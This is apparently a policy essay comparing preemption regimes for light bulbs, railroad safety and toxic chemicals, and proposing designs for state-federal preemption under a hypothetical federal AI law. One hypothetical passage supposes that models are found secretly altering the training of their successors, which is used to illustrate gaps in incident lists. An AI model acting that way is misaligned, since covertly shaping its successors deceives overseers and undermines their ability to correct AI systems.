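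A similar ban would be harder to write for AI. An air conditioner rating of 12 is clearly weaker than one of 13. But if an official replaced one test for bioweapon risk with another, a court would have to decide which was stricter, and a developer could argue that the official had to keep the old test as well. The ban also makes mistakes hard to fix, because only Congress can loosen a standard that turns out to be too strict. It would work best for simple quantities, such as the 72-hour deadline for developers to report an incident. The FRONTIER Act's one-way rule on thresholds points in the opposite direction, toward less coverage.

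### The light-bulb clause

Congress had seen DOE miss deadlines for decades when it wrote new rules for light bulbs in 2007, so it added a fallback. Under the law, if DOE "fails to complete a rulemaking" as directed, or issues a rule that saves too little energy, it must ban the sale of bulbs that produce less than 45 lumens of light per watt. An old 60-watt incandescent bulb produces about 13 lumens per watt, and the halogen bulbs that replaced it do only somewhat better. The fallback would therefore remove both from the market and leave mainly LEDs and compact fluorescents.

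| Date in the 2007 law | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2014 | DOE begins its review | DOE published a first planning document in December 2013 |
| January 1, 2017 | DOE publishes any new standard | It published none |
| From January 1, 2018 | California and Nevada may apply the fallback early | California used this power |
| January 1, 2020 | The fallback applies nationwide | DOE denied that it applied |

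Congress made the middle deadline hard to meet. From 2011 to 2017, a clause in its spending bills barred DOE from using money to implement or enforce the standards for incandescent bulbs. DOE concluded that it couldn't analyze whether to change them, so in 2016 it assumed that the fallback would take effect automatically. On the day before President Trump's first inauguration, it published broader definitions that would have applied the 45-lumen-per-watt standard to many decorative and specialty bulbs.

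The new administration withdrew the broader definitions in September 2019. In December, the Department of Energy (DOE) decided in *Energy Conservation Program* (2019) that the existing standards for incandescent bulbs did not need to change. DOE reasoned that the 2017 deadline applied only if it first decided that a stricter standard was needed. Since it had decided that none was needed, it concluded that it had missed no deadline and that the fallback did not apply.

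DOE had some support for this reading. Under the text, DOE must publish a rule by 2017 "if" it determines that the standards should be amended. Congress also ordered a second review of incandescent bulbs to begin by January 2020, which would have been strange if it expected those bulbs to be illegal by then. LED bulbs were not commercially practical in 2007, so DOE doubted that Congress had meant to rely on them.

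But on this reading, DOE could avoid the fallback by never deciding. State attorneys general pointed out that this would make the clause meaningless, since Congress wrote it for cases in which DOE did not finish its work. DOE also argued that a ban on sales is not a "standard", so the rule against weakening standards did not protect the ban. And it claimed that California and Nevada could not act either, because their exceptions depended on the same missed deadline. DOE's single interpretation thus removed both the national fallback and the states' power to replace it.

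### California acts on its own reading

The California Energy Commission had already put its own bulb standards into effect under the exception. In November 2019 it adopted the broader definitions that DOE had just abandoned, which extended the 45-lumen standard to five more types of bulb from January 1, 2020.

The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) and the American Lighting Association asked a federal judge to block the rules before they took effect. They argued that California, which buys 11% to 12% of the country's light bulbs, would disrupt a standardized global supply chain, Utility Dive reported. The judge refused on December 31, 2019. The *Order Denying Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2019) found that DOE had neither begun its review by January 2014 nor adopted a rule by January 2017, so California was probably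 free to act. The order doesn't discuss the planning document that DOE published in December 2013, but the missed 2017 date alone would have supported much the same ruling. Two weeks later NEMA (2020) announced that it had dropped the suit.

The dispute took much longer in the rest of the country. Fifteen states, New York City, the District of Columbia and six advocacy groups challenged DOE's position in the Second Circuit in November 2019. The parties filed their arguments, but the court never decided the case, because the Biden administration began reconsidering the policy in 2021.

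In May 2022 the Department of Energy (DOE) reversed itself, concluding in *Energy Conservation Program* (2022) that it had not finished the review in time, had not properly considered a 45-lumen standard for all the bulbs the law covered, and had never compared the savings. Any one of these failures was enough to trigger the fallback, which DOE wrote "should have been effective as of January 1, 2020". DOE phased in enforcement to give stores and manufacturers time to adjust, and full enforcement at retail began in July 2023, three and a half years after the date Congress had set. DOE expected the bulb rules to save consumers nearly $3 billion a year, according to LED professional's *DOE Finalizes Two New Rules for General Service Lamps* (2022).

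In April 2024, DOE raised the minimum for most ordinary bulbs to more than 120 lumens per watt, starting in 2028. It had taken so long over the first standard that LEDs far exceeding 45 lumens per watt had become cheap.

### Who decides that a deadline has passed

The light-bulb clause failed nationally because DOE had to decide whether its own review met the law's conditions and also had to issue the ban. Congress should have given DOE neither job. NEMA argued that the ban could not take effect until the Secretary of Energy ordered it, so even an undisputed failure by DOE might have had no effect unless DOE acted again.

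The clause worked in California because a state could act on its own reading of the law. The stricter standard went into effect while the manufacturers had to persuade a court that the state was wrong. Nationally, the states had to sue, and the weaker standard stayed in place while they waited, even though the legal question was nearly the same. Delay hurts the party that has to sue, and in a fast-moving field that could matter more than who eventually wins.

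The trigger also depended on too many judgments. DOE had to complete a review "in accordance with" four clauses, and lawyers could argue about each. Congress wrote a better trigger for metal halide lamps, which are common in warehouses and stadiums. Under the U.S. Code, preemption does not apply to certain California rules on these lamps if DOE fails to issue a final rule within 180 days of its deadline. Anyone can check whether DOE issued the rule in time by looking in the Federal Register.

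An AI statute could do the same. Congress could require the Under Secretary to publish updated minimum requirements for safety frameworks by a set date each year. If no update appeared, a fallback could take effect automatically on that date, such as a rule that every large developer follow the most recent tests from a named scientific body. Congress would still have to define an update, because an official could republish last year's requirements with a new date. Letting states act when they believe the condition for the fallback has been met, subject to court review, would be a useful check.

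### State waivers

EPCA lets a state with its own efficiency standard petition DOE for an exemption from preemption. The state must prove that it has unusual and compelling energy or water needs. DOE must still refuse if manufacturers show that the state standard would significantly burden them nationally or take useful products off the market.

DOE officials told GAO that the 1987 compromise made waivers considerably harder to get, and in the next twenty years the department received only one petition. California asked to limit the water that washing machines use. DOE denied the request in 2006, and its *State Petitions* archive records that California asked it to reconsider. The Ninth Circuit overturned the denial as arbitrary in 2009 and sent the petition back to DOE, but California never got to enforce its limits. In 2010, DOE rejected Massachusetts's request for a stricter furnace standard.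 DOE appears never to have granted a waiver under the 1987 test, so in practice the federal standard has been a ceiling.

California has done much better under the Clean Air Act, which also preempts state emission standards for new cars but puts the burden on the federal government. The EPA must grant California a waiver unless it finds one of a few specific defects, such as that the state has no compelling need for its own standards. Other states may then copy California's rules, so carmakers face two sets of standards rather than fifty. The EPA has granted California dozens of waivers since the late 1960s, and several of the state's standards later became national ones. But waivers for the state's climate rules have depended on who is president. The EPA denied one in 2008 and granted it in 2009, then withdrew part of another in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In June 2025 Congress used the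 Congressional Review Act to revoke three waivers, including one for California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had advised that waivers were not rules that Congress could revoke this way. California and ten other states challenged the revocation in court the same day. If they lose, the EPA can't grant similar waivers again without a new law.

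## Railroad safety: preemption only where a federal rule covers the subject

The preemption clause of the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970, now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, lets a state adopt or keep a railroad safety law without a waiver until the Secretary of Transportation issues a regulation or order "covering the subject matter of the State requirement". States therefore keep their power over any subject the department never acts on, which avoids null preemption.

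Even when a federal rule covers a subject, a state may have a stricter rule if that rule is necessary to reduce an "essentially local" hazard, is compatible with federal law, and does not unreasonably burden interstate commerce.

This is a form of conditional preemption, but the department has to meet the condition only once for each subject. The clause doesn't limit how old a federal rule may be or require it to give a minimum level of protection.

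### What counts as covering a subject

In February 1988 a CSX train hit Thomas Easterwood's truck at a crossing in Cartersville, Georgia, and killed him. His widow sued, arguing that the train was going too fast and that the crossing lacked adequate warning devices. In *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Easterwood* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Railroad Safety Act can preempt negligence claims as well as state statutes. But to defeat a claim, a railroad has to show that a federal regulation "substantially subsume[s]" the subject of the claim, not merely that it touches on it.

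The speed claim failed. Federal regulations from 1971 set a maximum speed for each class of track. The limit at this crossing was 60 miles an hour, and the train had been going between 32 and 50. Easterwood's widow argued that regulators had set the limits to prevent derailments, not collisions with cars. The Court answered that the purpose didn't matter, because preemption under the clause depends only on whether a regulation covers the subject. It also thought the department had dealt with crossings in other ways, mainly through gates and signals.

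Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on this point. He thought a regulation could not cover a danger that the department had never examined, and in 1971 the department had declined to consider factors such as the number of people living near the track. He warned of a "jurisdictional gap".

The claim also didn't qualify for the exception for local hazards. The Court reasoned that negligence law is a general rule, even though its application depends on the facts of each case.

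The claim about warning devices survived because the federal regulations specified devices for projects that used federal money, and so did not apply to this crossing. Georgia had planned to install a gate there with federal money, but the gate needed a traffic island, the city refused to approve one, and the state spent the money elsewhere. If Georgia had built the gate as planned, the regulations would have preempted the claim.

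### A basic sign that blocked a lawsuit

In October 1993 a train killed Dedra Shanklin's husband at a crossing in Gibson County, Tennessee. The crossing had basic warning signs but no gates or flashing lights. Shanklin won $430,765 from the railroad, but the Supreme Court overturned the award in *Norfolk Southern Railway Co. v. Shanklin* (2000). It held that federal regulations covered the subject because the state had put up the signs with federal money.

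The state had installed the signs under a program to provide a minimum level of protection at every crossing. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that installing them should not preempt state law that required more. The Court rejected this reading of the government's own regulations. The majority said it did not matter whether conditions at the crossing had since changed so that gates would now be appropriate.

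One reasonable argument for the result is that the state had chosen the signs, so it may seem unfair to make the railroad pay because they were inadequate. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, quoted in NNBW's *Supreme Court protects railroads against some crossings lawsuits*, wrote that states were free to install better devices but could not "hold the railroad responsible for the adequacy of those devices". But a railroad's crews pass through its crossings every day, and in *Easterwood* the Court had suggested that the threat of liability could encourage railroads to tell the state which crossings were dangerous. After *Shanklin*, a railroad had much less to lose by not reporting a dangerous crossing that had federally funded signs.

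Justice Stephen Breyer joined the majority but agreed with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent that letting minimum standards preempt such claims went against common sense. He thought the regulations required preemption, but that the agency could amend them if it wanted a different result. It is unlikely to do so if it has stopped paying attention to the subject.

The two cases show the main weakness of the 1970 clause. A 1971 speed limit that did not account for the surrounding population preempted a claim about a 1988 crash, and a basic sign preempted a claim that the crossing needed a gate. In a later case, the people suing a railroad asked the Supreme Court whether reflective tape could also preempt a claim if a state used federal money to put it on an existing sign.

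### The Minot derailment

At about 1:40 a.m. on January 18, 2002, a Canadian Pacific freight train derailed just outside Minot, North Dakota. Five tank cars burst and released about 147,000 gallons of anhydrous ammonia, a fertilizer that burns the eyes and lungs. In the freezing air, the vapor spread over neighborhoods where more than 11,000 people lived. One man died while trying to escape, and more than 300 people were injured, some with lasting eye or lung damage.

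The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates rail accidents, traced the derailment to cracks in the steel bars that joined two lengths of rail. The railroad's inspections had failed to find the cracks before the bars broke. The Board also criticized the federal rules on rail joints for not requiring inspections good enough to catch such cracks in time.

Hundreds of residents sued Canadian Pacific. In 2006 Daniel Hovland, a federal judge in North Dakota, dismissed a class action, ruling that federal regulations covered track inspection. The residents argued that the railroad had broken those regulations, but Hovland found that the preemption clause made no exception for violations. He thought that the law was unfair to innocent bystanders and that only Congress could change it. A federal judge in Minnesota, where the railroad had its American headquarters, dismissed similar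 suits the next year.

The federal rules on rail joints were too weak to make the railroad find the cracks, and they also prevented the residents from recovering damages.

Congress amended the clause in August 2007, as part of a much larger law on the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. The amendment protects state damages claims against a railroad that violated a federal safety regulation, a plan it had created under such a regulation, or a state law that the clause allows. Congress applied the change to all pending claims from events "on or after January 18, 2002", the date of the derailment.

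Canadian Pacific argued that Congress could not constitutionally change the outcome of pending cases in this way. The Eighth Circuit rejected the argument in 2008 and sent the Minnesota suits back to state court, more than six years after the accident.

The amendment solved the residents' problem but not the problem of outdated rules. People can now sue a railroad for breaking a federal regulation, but a railroad that obeys a weak regulation still has the defense it had under *Easterwood*. If Canadian Pacific had done every inspection the federal rules required and still missed the cracks, the 2007 amendment would probably not have helped the residents.

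The provision on a company's own plans could do more to keep an AI law up to date. Large developers would presumably revise their safety frameworks under the FRONTIER Act as their models improve. If people could sue for damages when a developer broke its own framework, the duties that courts enforced would change as the framework did. But developers would then have a reason to promise as little as possible, so the government would still need to set minimum requirements.

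### Two people in the cab

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which writes the Department of Transportation's railroad safety regulations, did not set a minimum crew size for trains until 2024. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and some railroads began running trains with one. In July 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The FRA asked an advisory committee to study crew size. When the committee's working group could not agree, the FRA proposed a two-person minimum, with exceptions, in March 2016.

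In May 2019, under President Trump, the FRA withdrew the proposal, saying that its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. If it had done only that, the nine states with crew laws could have kept them. But the FRA also announced that it had affirmatively decided that no regulation was appropriate, and that it intended this decision to "negatively preempt" every state law on crew size.

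This idea came from a 1978 Supreme Court case about oil tankers in Puget Sound. The Court wrote that a federal failure to regulate can preempt state law if it "takes on the character of a ruling" that no regulation is appropriate. The idea has some logic, since an agency may study a danger and conclude that any rule would do more harm than good. But under the 1970 clause, states keep their power until a federal regulation or order covers the subject. If a decision to do nothing counts as coverage, an agency can create null preemption whenever it likes.

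Washington, California and Nevada challenged the order, and the Ninth Circuit vacated it in *Transp. Div. of Int'l Ass'n-SMART v. FRA* (Callahan and Christen, 2021). The court agreed that nobody reading a proposal for a two-person minimum could have guessed that it would end in a ban on two-person laws, so the agency should have let the public comment on the ban.

Judge Consuelo Callahan's majority opinion went further and held that the order did not preempt the state laws. Earlier cases that found preemption were different, she reasoned, because they involved conduct that a federal agency already regulated. In 1989, for instance, the same court had held that Montana could not require a caboose on long trains, because the FRA had two regulations on cabooses. Callahan also noted that Congress had protected stricter state rules for local hazards, and that the FRA had not explained why such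 rules could not coexist with its order. For example, help might take a long time to reach a lone engineer whose train broke down on a mountain pass in winter.

Judge Morgan Christen would have left the preemption question undecided. The majority also accepted that a federal order can sometimes preempt state law by implication. The FRA or another agency could therefore try again with a better explanation and proper notice, especially outside the western states where the Ninth Circuit's decisions are binding.

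The majority was also skeptical of the FRA's evidence. Accident data can easily miss the benefit of a second crew member because prevented accidents aren't reported, and data on AI incidents will have the same gap.

Under President Biden, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) reversed its position, and its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) made two-person crews the default. The largest railroads can use one-person crews only if the FRA agrees that doing so would be at least as safe. Smaller railroads can often do so by notifying the agency and adopting certain safety measures, and those with established one-person operations can carry hazardous materials with one-person crews. At least 11 states had passed crew-size laws by then, according to Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)*. The FRA wrote that it expected its rule to preempt those laws.

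Railroads and their trade groups sued. In *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld the rule on August 11, 2026, by two votes to one. It held that an agency can act without perfect statistics. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented because she thought the FRA had not adequately explained its change of position or considered the cost, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. The trade groups said they were considering their options, and the rule appears to still be in force as of early December 2026.

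| Date | Federal action | State crew laws |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | FRA proposes a two-person minimum | In force |
| May 2019 | FRA withdraws the proposal | Barred, in the FRA's view |
| February 2021 | Ninth Circuit vacates the withdrawal | Enforceable again |
| June 2024 | The two-person rule takes effect | Barred, in the FRA's view |
| August 2026 | Eleventh Circuit upholds the rule | No change |

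The FRA claimed in 2019 that states could not regulate crew size because no federal rule was needed, and in 2024 that they could not because a federal rule now existed. The 2024 claim is much stronger, since the clause plainly allows a regulation to preempt state law. But under that claim, a state can no longer require two people on a small railroad's chemical train if the federal rule allows one, unless the state can show a local hazard.

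BLET, a union that represents train crews, praised the second Trump administration for defending the Biden-era rule in court. If a later administration repeals the rule without replacing it, states should regain authority over the subject under the 1970 clause. The FRONTIER Act's bar on state law would remain after a similar repeal.

### The same clause in an AI law

Suppose Congress passes an AI law with the railroad clause, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issues a single regulation in 2028. The regulation requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and lists which kinds of incidents count. The Under Secretary has not yet regulated the security of model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

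In 2030 California passes a law that requires developers to report incidents within 24 hours and to keep weights on hardware that limits how fast anyone can copy data out.

Federal law would preempt the 24-hour deadline, because the 2028 regulation covers when developers must report. California could still enforce the weight security requirement, because no federal regulation covers it. The exception for local hazards would not protect the deadline, because a model that people use in every state is not a local hazard.

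So far the clause works well. Developers have one reporting deadline, and the public gets some protection on a subject that the federal government has neglected. California's weight security law also gives developers a reason to ask the Under Secretary for a national rule. Hills wanted state laws to put this kind of pressure on Congress, but here it falls on an agency, one subject at a time.

Suppose that in 2031 researchers find models secretly altering the training of their successors. The federal list of incidents does not include this, so California adds it to its own list. A developer would argue that the 2028 regulation covers incident reporting as a whole, including the choice of which incidents to leave out, while California would argue that it covers only the listed incidents. *Easterwood* gives the developer some support, because the Court held that a speed limit written for track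 conditions also covered the danger at crossings. A court might therefore hold that the regulation covers the newly discovered danger, even though nobody knew about it when the regulation was written.

The Under Secretary could also displace the weight security law with a weak regulation. A rule requiring only strong passwords for employees with access to the weights might be enough, if a court decided that it covered weight security. California could not then enforce its stricter requirement, much as Shanklin could not hold the railroad responsible for a crossing that had only basic signs. Developers who disliked California's law would have good reason to lobby for such a rule.

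### Wording that would let coverage lapse

Congress could fix much of this by defining "covering" in the statute. The simplest approach is an age limit:

"A regulation covers a subject only for three years after the Under Secretary issues or substantially revises it."

The 2028 regulation would then stop preempting state law in 2031, though developers would still have to follow it. The first dispute would be over the meaning of "substantially", because an official might change the deadline from 72 hours to 71 and claim three more years of preemption for the whole regulation. Congress could require the Under Secretary to review each part and publish evidence that it still works, but states and developers would argue about whether the evidence was good enough. The statute would also have to address what happens when a court blocks a revision, as courts did with the cigarette warnings. If the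 old regulation kept its preemptive effect during the lawsuit, a developer could prolong that effect by suing.

An age limit would do nothing about a new danger that appeared in the first year. A second sentence could deal with that:

"A regulation covers a hazard only if the Under Secretary identified that hazard when issuing the regulation and the regulation requires developers to reduce or report it."

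This is close to the position Thomas took in *Easterwood*. California could add the newly discovered kind of incident at once, without waiting for federal officials to acknowledge that their list was incomplete. Parties would probably dispute how broadly a hazard can be described. An Under Secretary who wanted to keep the states out could identify "all risks from loss of control" and require a one-line report about them. A court would have to decide whether that was specific enough, but could do so from the regulation and the explanation published with it.

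Congress would create a poor test if it instead wrote that a regulation stops covering a subject when it "no longer provides adequate protection", although that wording would address the concern most directly. Every attempt to enforce a state law could turn into a trial over the quality of the federal rule, with experts on both sides, and judges in California and Texas might reach opposite conclusions. A developer would not know which law applied until the appeals were over, which would defeat the purpose of a national standard.

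Because of the crew dispute, the statute should also say that only a regulation in force, not a decision against regulating, can cover a subject. Exemptions would still create some hard cases. If the Under Secretary required strict security for model weights but exempted companies with less than $50 million in revenue, a small developer would argue that the regulation covered it and set its duties at zero, while a state would argue that the Under Secretary had decided not to regulate small developers. Congress should settle this in the text, preferably by letting states regulate the exempt companies, since a small company can also lose the weights of a dangerous model.

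## Toxic chemicals: preemption that ends when the agency misses a deadline

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which governs industrial chemicals, is the closest American precedent for a bar on state law that lapses when a federal agency is late. Under its 2016 amendments, states cannot add restrictions on a chemical while the EPA reviews its safety, but they regain that power if the EPA misses its deadline. The EPA missed the deadline for all of the first twenty chemicals subject to this rule, and few states have used the regained power.

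### How state laws led to the 2016 reform

The original 1976 act let the EPA restrict a chemical already on the market only if the agency proved an "unreasonable risk" and chose the least burdensome way to deal with it. In 1989 the EPA banned nearly all products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not properly considered milder measures. In the act's first forty years, the EPA restricted only about five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under this power.

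Much like the railroad clause, the 1976 act preempted state law only where the EPA had acted, so the agency's inactivity left states free to legislate. Several banned certain flame retardants or restricted chemicals in children's products. This gave manufacturers a reason to want a stronger EPA, as Hills would have predicted. Michal Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 amendments and later ran the EPA's chemicals office. She recalled that avoiding a patchwork of state laws was one of the main reasons manufacturers supported the reform, according to Holland & Knight's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026).

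Reform still took years. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* recounts that Senator Frank Lautenberg had introduced reform bills in five consecutive Congresses by 2012. He died in 2013, and President Obama signed the act named after him on June 22, 2016. The act dropped the least-burdensome test and gave the EPA a deadline for each stage of its work.

### How the pause works

Section 18 of the act, the preemption clause in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, ties each change in state power to a federal step or a missed deadline.

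1. The EPA spends nine months to a year deciding whether a chemical is a high priority. States may still restrict it.
2. Once the EPA designates the chemical, it must begin a risk evaluation. It has six months to publish the scope, which lists the hazards and uses it will examine, and three years to finish. It may extend the three-year deadline by up to six months.
3. When the EPA publishes the scope, the pause begins. States may not create new restrictions on the hazards and uses in the scope, but they can keep enforcing the ones they have.
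4. The pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or when the deadline passes, whichever comes first.
5. If the EPA formally determines that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, lasting preemption begins. If it finds a risk, it must write a rule to remove it, and states stay free to act until that rule takes effect. Lasting preemption applies to existing state restrictions as well as new ones, but only for the hazards and uses that the federal action covers.

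The three years start when the agency designates a chemical, not when it publishes the scope, so publishing the scope late shortens the pause. In December 2024 the EPA designated five more chemicals, including vinyl chloride. By late October 2026, about 16 months after the final scopes were due, it had not published any of them. If it published one this month, the pause would last only a year, or 18 months with the extension.

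The table follows TCEP, a flame retardant used in some foams, fabrics and paints. The planned dates for its rule come from the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

| Date | Federal step on TCEP | New state restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | The EPA starts deciding its priority | Allowed |
| December 2019 | The EPA designates it and begins the evaluation | Allowed |
| August 2020 | The EPA publishes the scope, two months late | Paused |
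| December 2022 | The three-year deadline passes | Allowed, unless the EPA extended the deadline |
| June 2023 | The longest possible extension ends | Allowed |
| September 2024 | The EPA publishes the evaluation and finds an unreasonable risk | Allowed |
| September 2025 | The deadline for a proposed rule passes | Allowed |
| December 2026 | The EPA plans to propose a rule | Allowed |
| December 2027 | The EPA plans to issue the final rule | Barred within the rule's scope once it takes effect |

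The pause on TCEP lasted 28 to 34 months. If the EPA keeps to its current plan, the period in which states can act again will last at least four and a half years.

### Exemptions and waivers

States can keep enforcing restrictions they placed on specific chemicals before April 22, 2016, whatever the EPA later decides. New York, for example, can keep its ban on TCEP in products for young children, which took effect in 2013.

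The act also protects anything a state does under a law that was in effect on August 31, 2003. EPA takes this to include regulations that states have yet to write, according to its *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*. California can therefore keep adding chemicals to its warning list under Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure. States may also require information that the federal government doesn't, and injured people can still sue for damages.

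The pause never applied to the first ten chemicals the EPA reviewed under the new law. It also doesn't apply to reviews that manufacturers request. Otherwise a company facing a state ban could block the ban by asking for a federal review.

A state that wants to act during a pause can apply for a waiver. The EPA must grant it if peer-reviewed science supports the state's restriction and the restriction would not unduly burden interstate commerce or violate federal law. It must also grant one if the state enacted or proposed its restriction by a deadline that falls no later than the day the EPA publishes its scope. If the EPA doesn't answer within 110 days, the state gets the waiver automatically ten days later, and nobody can challenge that approval in court.

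This is much better for states than the appliance law, under which a state without a waiver stays barred for as long as the Department of Energy delays. But the automatic approval covers only the pause. To escape lasting preemption, a state must show that "compelling conditions" justify its law, and its request is not automatically approved if the EPA misses the 180-day deadline to respond.

### Twenty missed deadlines

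The EPA finished nine of its first ten chemical evaluations between two and seven months late, even after using its six-month extension, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). These delays didn't affect state power, because the pause didn't apply to those chemicals.

The next twenty evaluations began in December 2019, so they were due by December 2022, or by June 2023 with the extension. Freedhoff, Karakitsos and colleagues (2025), in *TSCA Roundup*, report that the EPA missed the deadline for all twenty and that every pause has expired.

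By October 22, 2026, the EPA had finished ten of the twenty evaluations, according to its *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*. Counting from June 2023, they were 15 to 35 months late. Nine others had reached the draft stage, and the agency had published only the scope for the last, a flame retardant called TPP.

A court-approved settlement requires the EPA to finish the remaining ten reviews by December 31, 2026, but Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the agency has asked for extensions before. Even if the EPA meets that date, these reviews will have taken seven years, twice the maximum Congress allowed.

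The rules that follow an evaluation have been even slower. The EPA found in September 2020 that HBCD, another flame retardant, posed an unreasonable risk. The law gave the agency a year to propose a rule, but it had not proposed one by late October 2026.

EPA officials told GAO that the main cause was a lack of money and staff. The 2016 act greatly expanded the agency's duties, but the agency's funding for this work stayed about level for six years. The act let the EPA charge manufacturers fees to cover up to a quarter of the cost, but the first fee schedule brought in only about 13% of a cost estimate that the agency itself called "artificially low". GAO agreed that resources were short but also criticized the EPA for having no long-term plan to recruit and keep the experts it needed.

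Changes of administration added to the delay. In 2021 the EPA reopened most of the first ten evaluations, partly because it had assumed that workers always wore proper protective equipment. The second Trump administration then set out to revise the evaluation procedure again.

The prospect of losing preemption doesn't seem to have made the EPA work faster. When a pause lapses, the loss falls on manufacturers, who can lobby the agency but can't hire toxicologists for it. Environmental groups sued in September 2023, after the last pause had expired, and their lawsuits led to the current court-ordered dates.

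### Why few states used the opening

Few states had written comparable regulations for the affected chemicals by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026).

Washington comes closest. In May 2023 it adopted limits on phthalates, a group of plastic softeners, in vinyl flooring. The limits cover five of the twenty chemicals. Washington acted five months after the three-year deadline but a month before the longest possible extension would have ended, so whether it needed the lapse depends on whether the EPA had extended the deadline. Washington had started work on phthalates under a 2019 state law before the pause began, so the lapse probably did not prompt its decision.

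Other states probably held back mainly because a law passed in the gap may not last long. Once a federal rule takes effect, it displaces any newer state restriction within its scope, even if the rule is years late. The EPA has usually seemed to be a year or two from finishing. A state legislature that spent that time fighting over a chemical might see its law preempted soon after companies had begun to comply.

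States also lack the staff to evaluate chemicals. If the EPA needs seven years for one evaluation, a state agency with a handful of toxicologists can't easily do its own. A state can ban a chemical without an evaluation, but its legislators then have less evidence to cite when the industry says the science is unsettled.

States often had easier options, because they can restrict chemicals in cosmetics, food and medical devices at any time. TSCA doesn't cover those products. In 2024 California banned DEHP, one of the five phthalates, from intravenous bags starting in 2030, and it could have done so even during the pause.

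States sometimes act while the EPA is still working. In 2020 Minnesota and New York each banned some uses of the solvent TCE, one of the ten chemicals without a pause. Minnesota did so after regulators found that a factory near St. Paul had been emitting too much of it for years. Legislators there had angry constituents and a specific case to point to, which a missed federal deadline does not give them.

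The lapse may still have had some value, because a state that discovered a serious problem with one of the twenty chemicals could have responded at once. But a lapse gives the public little extra protection if few states act during it.

### Complaints from both sides

States objected to the pause from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in Proposed Amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2015) noted that the Senate's version could block new state restrictions for "up to several years" while the EPA studied a chemical. Attorneys general from nine states had already opposed an earlier bill because it would override state environmental laws, according to the Washington State Attorney General's *State environmental laws would be preempted under proposed law*.

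Their concern was reasonable, because the pause is a temporary form of null preemption. It applies to chemicals that the EPA has just identified as possibly dangerous, and for more than two years neither the states nor the federal government might have a new restriction in place. The best defense of the pause is that a company shouldn't have to redesign a product for one state shortly before a federal decision that might require something else, but this defense holds only if the federal decision comes soon.

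Industry got less certainty than it hoped for. Holland & Knight report that Freedhoff blamed poor execution of the law, especially its funding, rather than the preemption clause. A manufacturer of TCEP has known since 2024 that the EPA considers the chemical an unreasonable risk, but it doesn't know what the federal rule will require or whether a state will act first.

Under a 2024 regulation, the EPA makes one finding for the whole chemical, so a single dangerous use is enough for a finding of unreasonable risk. In September 2025 the EPA proposed returning to a separate finding for each use. Industry groups welcomed the proposal because a finding that one use is safe would stop states from restricting that use, while attorneys general from 14 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA’s Chemical Risk Plan Draws Industry Support, State Pushback*.

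The change could take a good deal of power from states without an amendment to the statute. Suppose the EPA finds that eight of a chemical's ten uses are safe. Under the 2024 regulation, states could restrict all ten until a federal rule took effect. If the EPA instead made a separate finding for each use, states would immediately lose authority over the eight. That may be sensible if the EPA examined those uses carefully, but if it had not, states could only seek a waiver or sue.

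Congress has considered changing the act too. A House discussion draft from January 2026 would have the EPA consider a foreseeable use only if it is "more likely than not" to occur (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026)). That would narrow the EPA's reviews, but it could leave states more room to regulate, because preemption extends only to uses that the EPA covers. A Senate draft in February dealt mainly with new chemicals.

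Neither draft has become law. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that Congress put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached and extended the EPA's power to collect fees only until December 11, 2026. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought that another extension was possible before the new Congress takes over in January, but that larger changes were not.

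### A lapsing bar for AI

An AI version would need a federal duty with a date, a failure that anyone can observe, and states that are ready to act.

Congress could tie the FRONTIER Act's bar on state law to the Act's yearly review of framework requirements. The bar would lapse on July 1 of any year in which the Under Secretary had not yet published an update. As with TSCA's pause, no official would have to declare that the agency had failed. The weakness of the light-bulb fallback was that it required such a declaration.

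The time limit would have to be much shorter than TSCA's. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold each year, the rate used earlier, it would fall about thirteenfold during a 28-month pause like the one on TCEP.

For frontier AI, the deadline would also have to recur. TSCA sets no date by which the EPA must re-examine a finished rule or a finding that a chemical is safe, so lasting preemption can continue however old the science becomes. The lapse of preemption under TSCA guards only against an agency that never finishes its first review. A yearly deadline would also guard against an agency that finishes the review and then fails to keep the standard up to date.

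States are better prepared for AI than they were for the twenty chemicals, since three already have frontier AI laws. If Congress suspended those laws instead of voiding them, they would come back into force on the day preemption ended. Other states could now pass laws that would take effect only on that day. Developers would then know which state laws they would face if the Under Secretary missed the deadline.

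Congress would also have to decide what happens to those state laws when the Under Secretary finishes an update late. If the federal update displaced them immediately, as a late EPA rule does, states would have little reason to prepare. Congress could let any state law that took effect during a lapse stay in force for at least two years. Developers would have the burden of following two sets of rules during that time, so they would work to prevent a lapse.

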